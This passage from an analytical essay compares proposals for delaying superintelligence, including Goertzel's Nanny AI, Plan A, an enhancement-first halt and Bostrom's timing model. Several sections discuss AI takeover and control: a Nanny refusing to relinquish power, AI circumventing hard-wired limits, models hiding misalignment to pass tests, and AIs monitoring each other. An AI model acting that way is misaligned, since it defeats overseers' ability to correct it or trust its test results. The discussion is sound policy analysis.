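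He supported the first premise by pointing to rivalry between countries. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. He thought even selective bans would probably fail without a Nanny to enforce them, because regulators are slow.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state races partly because it can't trust the other to hold back. A working Nanny would make this trust unnecessary by stopping any state that tried to race. Governments might still have to agree to switch it on, but once it was running, they wouldn't have to keep renewing the agreement through every election and crisis, whereas the AI Futures Project's proposed deal could collapse in any year.

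The drawback is that governments can't correct a restriction they can't abandon. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny took over, and he answers only "Oops."

### Whether a limited AI is easier to make safe

Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute now called MIRI, disputed the fourth premise. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a superintelligence safe.

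Goertzel's list of features makes this plausible. The Nanny would have to avoid acts whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, which would require predicting what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. Its designers would have to define "scarcity" and "dangerous technology" so well that a system more intelligent than they are couldn't find a disastrous interpretation. They might get only one attempt, because the finished system would resist changes to its goals.

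Goertzel had answered a similar complaint in 2011, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that kept its friendly goals. He found this wholly implausible. A self-improving AI has to preserve its goals every time it rewrites itself, and people can't foresee much about a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. A Nanny only has to keep the world safe for a while and hardly changes, so he thought building one was "merely" a very difficult engineering project.

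Goertzel is right that a system that barely changes avoids one hard problem. Muehlhauser and Salamon could accept this, since they claim only that most of the problems remain. Building a Nanny first helps only if it is easier to get right than superintelligence. Suppose a careful team would have a 30% chance of getting superintelligence right today and a 90% chance after a long period of study under a Nanny. If the team has a 50% chance of getting the Nanny right, building it first raises the overall chance of success to 45%. If the Nanny is as hard as superintelligence, the overall chance can't exceed 30%, and building it first gains nothing. With these invented numbers, the two approaches are equally likely to succeed when the team has a one in three chance of getting the Nanny right, so Goertzel needs the Nanny to be only slightly easier, provided that people use the time well.

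But Goertzel's answer also depended on the AI's design. He expected advanced AI to have explicitly written goals, like his own OpenCog project, and conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading models are closer to that harder case, because developers train them and can't simply write in a list of goals. Goertzel's design assumes from the start that researchers can program goals directly into an AI, while in Plan A's scenario they have learned to do this by 2038, after years of slowed development, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*.

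### Who would control it

Whoever built the Nanny could secretly program it to obey them alone. Goertzel answers that developers would have a reason not to try this, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them to get the password. This is a poor safeguard, because a government could protect its developers and honest developers would face the same suspicion. He also suggests building the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process. This would help more, but it requires the kind of cooperation the Nanny is supposed to replace.

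In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) think that building a Nanny may require a world government, which they consider unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. One might form if a single country gained an overwhelming military advantage, or if a disaster frightened states into giving up their sovereignty. Their example is a computer virus, based on limited AI, that wrecks infrastructure across the world.

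They also say that only a powerful global government could impose an ordinary ban on dangerous AI work. A world able to build a Nanny by agreement might therefore manage without one. The Nanny could still watch more closely than human inspectors and would keep watching after decades without incident, but these advantages seem small next to the risk of giving one machine control of the world's robots.

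### Whether it would give up power

Goertzel's Nanny would hand control to another AI, not back to people, so its deadline is dangerous if nobody has learned how to make the successor safe. In that case, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for ending its rule. If people solve the problem after 20 years, he is content for them to wait the other 180, since the Nanny would keep them alive and comfortable.

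The Nanny's duty to block technologies that threaten its work also conflicts with the plan to prepare a more intelligent successor, which requires research on exactly such a technology. It would have to decide which experiments counted as preparation and which as a threat. When the deadline came, it might calculate that staying in power would prevent more deaths than handing over to an untested successor. Its designers would need to rank its goals correctly for a situation two centuries away.

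Goertzel sees no reason why the Nanny would become a dictator. He thinks the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that the argument that AIs will seek power applies mainly to those competing with equals. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) later disagreed about whether built-in limits would hold in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, which doesn't mention the Nanny by name. Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AI would look for ways around hard-wired rules if they stopped it from achieving its final goals, even if it had no rivals. Goertzel replied that a carefully engineered AI wouldn't necessarily adopt a strategy just because it was useful for many goals.

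Muehlhauser's argument is the more worrying, because most of the Nanny's safeguards limit how it may pursue its other goals. Even a small risk of failure would add up over such a long rule. The Nanny would have an 82% chance of lasting 200 years without a failure if the annual risk were 0.1%, but only a 13% chance if it were 1%.

### Whether the race to build it would start the explosion

A team that could build a Nanny would have an AI at least as good at AI research as its own members, which is roughly the point at which an intelligence explosion could begin. The team would have to reach that point before anyone else, stop improving the AI, and then connect it to surveillance systems and robots everywhere while its rivals caught up. One reader of Goertzel's article objected that somebody else would be building a human-level AI in the meantime, and that the Nanny wouldn't necessarily be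 more powerful.

The review of Plan A raises a similar timing problem. According to the review, slowing AI research tenfold would likely take intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance. There is probably only a modest window between when AI becomes good enough to enforce such a slowdown and when the slowdown would come too late. A Nanny would have to arrive within a similar window.

Rivals might also attack the project. Turchin and colleagues warn that a state might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to stop another from creating an AI designed to suppress all others. Their scenario involves an AI that improves itself very quickly and goes to war at once, but a Nanny built by one country would give its rivals much the same reason to strike. Even announcing a plan to build such an AI could draw the attention of secret services. Turchin and colleagues also mention a less provocative AI that would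 leave others alone unless one began to improve dangerously fast.

One advantage of a single large project is that it might take more care over safety. Turchin and colleagues note that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, studied whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later programmes were less careful. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for their country's first device. If AI followed the same pattern, a project that was years ahead could use some of that time to work on safety. Today's leading developers are too evenly matched for that, so a government would first have to merge them or hold most of them back.

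### Weaker versions of the Nanny

Turchin and colleagues call a safety measure local if it makes one AI safe and global if it keeps every AI on Earth from being dangerous. Alignment by itself is local, because a company that aligns its own model doesn't make anyone else's safe. It can become global if a treaty spreads it, or if the first aligned AI gains enough power to prevent other AIs.

They sort global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many AIs there would eventually be:

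| Group | How it prevents disaster | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | A ban, or some other barrier, stops advanced AI everywhere | MIRI's treaty |
| One AI | The first powerful AI prevents others | Goertzel's Nanny |
| Many AIs | AIs watch each other and jointly stop any that turns dangerous | Plan A's use of AIs to monitor other AIs |
| Humans inside AI | Enhanced or uploaded people control AI or become part of it | Vinge's intelligence amplification |

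They also describe four possible levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that helps enforce a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large international system that relies more on stored knowledge than on original thought, and could include an uploaded person, running at high speed, as an "AI king". The third is a police force of many narrow AIs. The fourth and most powerful is Goertzel's version, which they think would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence.

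The idea of an uploaded ruler still has supporters. A reader discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested uploading wise and intelligent people and trusting them to turn themselves into something that would prevent superintelligence. The plan would start from human values, but those values would have to survive the uploads' changes to themselves.

Turchin and colleagues hope to find a level at which the AI is strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. They suggest building it from opaque neural networks, which would be hard for it to improve, and making it too big to escape over the internet. Opacity now looks like a weak safeguard, because today's models are opaque neural networks and already help their developers build better ones. It would also make the AI's goals harder to check.

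Weaker versions lose much of the Nanny's appeal, because making enforcement less dependent on politics requires solving more of the alignment problem first. A surveillance network that only raises an alarm doesn't need to understand human values, but governments still have to act on the alarm, and they may hesitate or disagree. If AI systems could bomb data centres on their own, as Tom Davidson suggests, people would have to trust them to judge when bombing was justified.

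### Plan A's handover to AI

The closest current idea comes at the end of Plan A. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, people would hand control to AIs once they were certain that the AIs were fully aligned. The scenario places this step around 2040 and describes it only in a speculative epilogue. One author wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion that people should mostly be leaving decisions to AIs by then, but admitted that AIs might not become philosophically competent enough by default and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

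Under Plan A, the handover would come after people had solved alignment, whereas Goertzel's Nanny would take power to give them time to solve it. Governments and inspectors would enforce Plan A's delay with help from AI, and superintelligence would follow when they lifted it. They would decide when to lift it based on evidence rather than a set date. 80,000 Hours reports that the delay could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, while Goertzel's Nanny would have to step aside within 200 years.

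The two proposals do share the assumption that a less capable AI is easier to make safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the hypothesis that, by default, people should hand over AI research and the continuing work of making AI safe to the least capable AIs that could do both, once they have made sure those AIs are aligned. Goertzel would instead use a limited AI to hold AI research back.

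Plan A would also avoid relying on a single AI by spreading power among many AIs of roughly equal ability, from several companies and countries and with different goals. The review of Plan A gives the plan only about a 70% chance of producing this balance. Their diversity might protect people less than it seems to, because the companies would publish their training methods and could all copy the same hidden flaw.

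Checking the AIs before the handover would depend heavily on lie detectors, which have about a 70% chance of becoming reliable in time, according to the review. Even a perfect lie detector would miss an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it was aligned. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

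## What the time gained would be used for and how much is enough

Plan A's handover and Goertzel's Nanny both rely on somebody solving alignment during the delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would halt AI and leave the problem to enhanced people. The AI Futures Project would assign the problem to AIs limited to the level of top human experts, and Dario Amodei would have current researchers study current models for another year or two. These plans need anywhere from a year to about half a century.

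### Halting AI and then enhancing people

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say they think alignment can be solved, but that people are nowhere near solving it and, worse, can't reliably tell whether they have. They compare AI researchers with alchemists, who felt sure of methods for making gold that didn't work. Scientists usually survive such mistakes because experiments correct them, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

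Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who can find the right answer from very little evidence, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. They think people enhanced one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising. Such people would still make mistakes, but might stop being systematically overconfident. Because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions, Yudkowsky and Soares see no large problem in aligning them. The two do take the risk of a power grab seriously, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution.

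Yudkowsky and Soares's plan assumes that greater intelligence brings good judgement, which is doubtful. Isaac Newton practised alchemy for decades, and Einstein spent much of his later life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Two cases don't prove much, and the plan calls for people more able than either. But it depends on overconfidence fading at that level, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence that it does.

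They insist that the halt has to come first. Even if weaker AI soon helped biologists to create such people, in their view these new researchers could not align a superintelligence within six years while the rest of the industry raced to build an unaligned one. They would need "a significant number of years or decades". The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at Soares's institute sets no fixed end to the halt, which would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

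Benson-Tilsen estimates that the first enhanced researchers are 21 to 31 years away with good funding. If they then worked on alignment for one or two decades, the halt would have to last roughly 30 to 50 years.

Whether that is worth attempting depends on how hard alignment is. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, the critic who argued with Daniel Kokotajlo about enhancement thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. On that view, ten more years of ordinary research would achieve very little, and the purpose of a longer halt would be to enhance human abilities. Kokotajlo also had other preparations in mind, including better public debate, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe.

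### Giving the problem to expert-level AIs

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that humans working alone probably wouldn't solve alignment in a decade. He said a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast and honestly trying to help, might plausibly do it in a few years.

80,000 Hours describes how Plan A would get there:

1. Developers build strong controls, with independently trained AIs watching each other and hostile testers looking for gaps.
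2. They use better training data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation.
3. They put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
4. The AIs develop systems that people can understand much better or even prove safe.

The AIs in the third stage have to be trustworthy enough to research how to make AI trustworthy. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says developers would start by using whatever useful work they could get from imperfect AIs to make the next ones more reliable. They would also deliberately create some misaligned AIs, under extreme security, to see what those AIs try to do.

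Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't take a month or two to fix each problem as it appeared. Kokotajlo answered that an intelligent AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so testing alone wouldn't reveal the worst failures. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safety measures also take time, just as seat belts add to the price of a car.

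Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails at the third stage. An AI that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't solve would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no set of correct answers for training an AI to do alignment research, and no way to check whether its proposed solutions would work.

Plan A addresses the first point by assuming the AIs may be dangerous and relying on guarded data centres to contain them. The second point is harder to address, and it limits how much time a billion AIs can save. Suppose people alone would need 50 years, and a tenth of that work is judging whether proposed solutions are sound. If AIs did everything else instantly but people still did the judging, the project would take five years, about as long as Plan A's pause at expert level. If judging were a third of the work, it would take about 17 years, and adding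 more AIs wouldn't help. People could let AIs check each other's proposals, but they would then be trusting AIs to judge whether a solution is sound before people can tell for themselves.

### A year or two with present models

Amodei asks for much less time. He believes even one or two extra years of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He fears that a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet by sometime between March and September 2027. If he is right about the date, an extra year or two would at least double the time researchers have left.

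Work on his plan can start immediately, because researchers already have the models and detailed records of some real failures. But present models may not show the failures that Kokotajlo worries about most, which only a more capable AI could hide. After a year or two, developers would probably be much better at preventing another Hugging Face attack but still not know whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence.

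Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has proposed a restriction of about the same length. His proposal, described in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*, would cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. By Greenblatt's formula, a 90% cut would slow human researchers to about 35% of their former speed and AI researchers to 10%. A two-year cut of this size would therefore delay AI by 1.3 to 1.8 years.

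Buterin would use the time mainly to build defences. Bitcoinist reports that he thinks superintelligence could be as little as five years away and wants to speed up protective technologies while governments add liability rules and other safeguards. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he also favoured tools that enhance human thought, including direct links between brains and computers, over AI that replaces it.

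Only part of this combination could be done in two years. Companies can repair software in weeks, and governments could stockpile protective equipment within a year or so. Brain interfaces with enough connections to matter are perhaps 9 to 15 years away, so Buterin's cut could at most give that work a start. According to Coinlive, one critic called the cut naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed it would be daunting but said the same was true of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

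### Which uses fit which restrictions

At a 7% yearly risk of collapse, the rate implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the proposals would compare like this:

| Use of the time | Years needed | Chance that a deal lasts that long | Restriction that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying present models | 1–2 | 87–93% | Limits on all leading developers |
| Building defences | 1–2 for the quickest | 87–93% | Buterin's compute cut |
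| Alignment research by expert-level AIs | About 10, including the years to reach that level | 50% | Plan A |
| Enhancement, then alignment research | 30–50 | 3–13% | A halt that also restricts research and chips |

An international deal could easily cover the year or two in Amodei's plan, but no company's lead is nearly that long. The plan therefore needs a law or an agreement that binds all the leading developers.

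Plan A would take roughly as long as its restriction would last, which leaves no margin. Lifland expects the plan to gain only about half that time. But a deal that failed after three years would still leave developers with three years of safety research done with steadily better AIs.

A halt followed by enhancement would leave far less time. If the halt collapsed after 15 years, the first enhanced researchers would still be children or not yet born. Limits on compute or chips alone would probably also weaken too soon. Even by the most optimistic estimate, they would last 15 to 30 years, ending at about the time the first enhanced people started work.

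This is a strong argument against relying on enhancement, but not against funding research into it, which would cost little compared with what AI companies spend.

### When waiting costs more than it gains

Even if long restrictions were easy to maintain, waiting until AI was safe would leave people exposed to the other disasters that Alexander hopes AI might prevent. At some point, another year of waiting adds more danger from those disasters than that year's research removes.

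Waiting would also lead directly to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A year's delay would cause fewer than 62 million deaths, because new treatments take time to reach people, but the number could still be very large.

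#### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom asks what would maximise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%.

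Developers can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. The best delay is then

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ]

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m<sub>0</sub> before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%). If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

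Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The bracket comes to 2.7, its logarithm is 0.99, and the best delay is 9.4 years. These are some of the other results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
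| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

The longest delays come when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly, but not so slowly that most people die while waiting. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable.

Rearranging the formula gives the risk of killing everyone at which to stop waiting and launch, which is (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r). This threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk. It is 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 69% if research cuts it by only 1% a year.

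The old and the young have conflicting interests, which are lost in the average of 40 years. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the same formula implies that a person with five years left should accept a 65% risk, while one with 70 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to people who are worse off should therefore go faster.

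His results are less robust when safety research is slow. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year is 29 years instead of none. The results also depend on superintelligence curing ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would drop from 97% to 33%.

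#### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years.

This conflicts with a halt now and partly supports Plan A, which also puts its main pause close to the dangerous level. But that pause would be much harder to arrange during an intelligence explosion. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use up its lead on safety work, but he puts today's leads at a few months. For a longer pause, governments would need to have inspectors and rules ready beforehand, and reaching AGI quickly would leave them less time to prepare.

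He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into the military. A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding it should, because each time a launch date arrived, people might prefer to wait a little longer.

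Plan A would avoid some of the deaths caused by delay, because its expert-level AIs would do medical research in the meantime. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. Bostrom's own reasoning favours a longer wait in that case. He says that if people could foresee ageing slowing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years might be no worse for them than waiting ten is now. His argument about deaths is therefore weaker against a slowdown that still produces new medicine than against a complete halt. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance.

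#### People who don't exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges that he left future generations for later work. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since policymakers may act on it.

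Haggstrom has two further objections. The first is that many people care about what happens after their deaths, and few would accept even a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. The second is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

He cites no survey for the first claim, but it is plausible, and it shows how much Bostrom's result depends on assuming that people mainly want a longer life. His demand for consent is reasonable but applies to delay too, since a forty-year halt would deprive many sick and elderly people of their chance of a cure without anyone having asked them.

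The usual case for delay among people who count future generations is that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a small reduction in its probability outweighs the deaths a delay would cause. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes that this follows from utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. An AI that replaced humanity might build a large and happy civilisation of its own, so a utilitarian who wants delay has to explain why that future would be worse. Most people could easily explain why, but the explanation has to appeal to something besides total well-being.

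### A worked stopping point

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks when a launch would give humanity the best chance of surviving. Each year of waiting lowers the risk from AI but exposes everyone to other causes of extinction. The best moment to launch comes when the AI risk has fallen to

b / (b + r)

where b is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and r is again the rate at which research reduces the risk from AI. Binder uses a yearly fall of 10% and other risks of 0.1% a year, which puts the stopping point at an AI risk of about 1%.

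Suppose the AI risk starts at 20%:

| Years of delay | AI risk at launch | Other risks so far | Chance that humanity survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 96.2% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 5.8% | 94.1% |

Binder calculates that the best delay is 29 years. With the same starting risk and the same progress in safety, Bostrom's formula gives eight months. The answers differ because Bostrom counts the 2.5% of existing people who would die each year, while Binder counts only events that would end humanity.

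Binder concludes from this that a government that feared for its own survival would accept more risk than is good for humanity. If it put its chance of destruction at 1% a year, it would launch once the AI risk fell below about 9%. A new safety method that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could do harm, because the government would then launch when humanity should still wait.

The example also assumes that the restriction can't fail. Suppose instead that it has a 7% chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse returns the world to the original 20% risk. The best delay becomes much shorter:

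| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay if the restriction can't fail | Best delay with a 7% yearly risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 3 years |

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, planning an eight-year delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 86%, far less than the 96% that a secure 29-year delay would give. If the restriction's collapse set off a race with a 50% risk of extinction, waiting would gain nothing, because each year's danger of collapse would cancel that year's progress. Making a restriction more reliable can therefore be worth more than planning a longer one.

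The table also shows how much the best length of delay depends on how the time is used. If expert-level AIs could halve the risk every year, three to seven years would be enough. If people working without such AIs reduced the risk by only 2% a year, the best delay would be far longer than any restriction is likely to last. Enhancement would help most in this second case, provided that people could keep the restriction in place until enhanced researchers were available.

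Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to follow such a rule. Bostrom suggests that developers base the launch date on test results instead of fixing it in advance. But in his model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1%, developers would need about 300 independent passes in a row, and an AI that was hiding its aims could pass them all.
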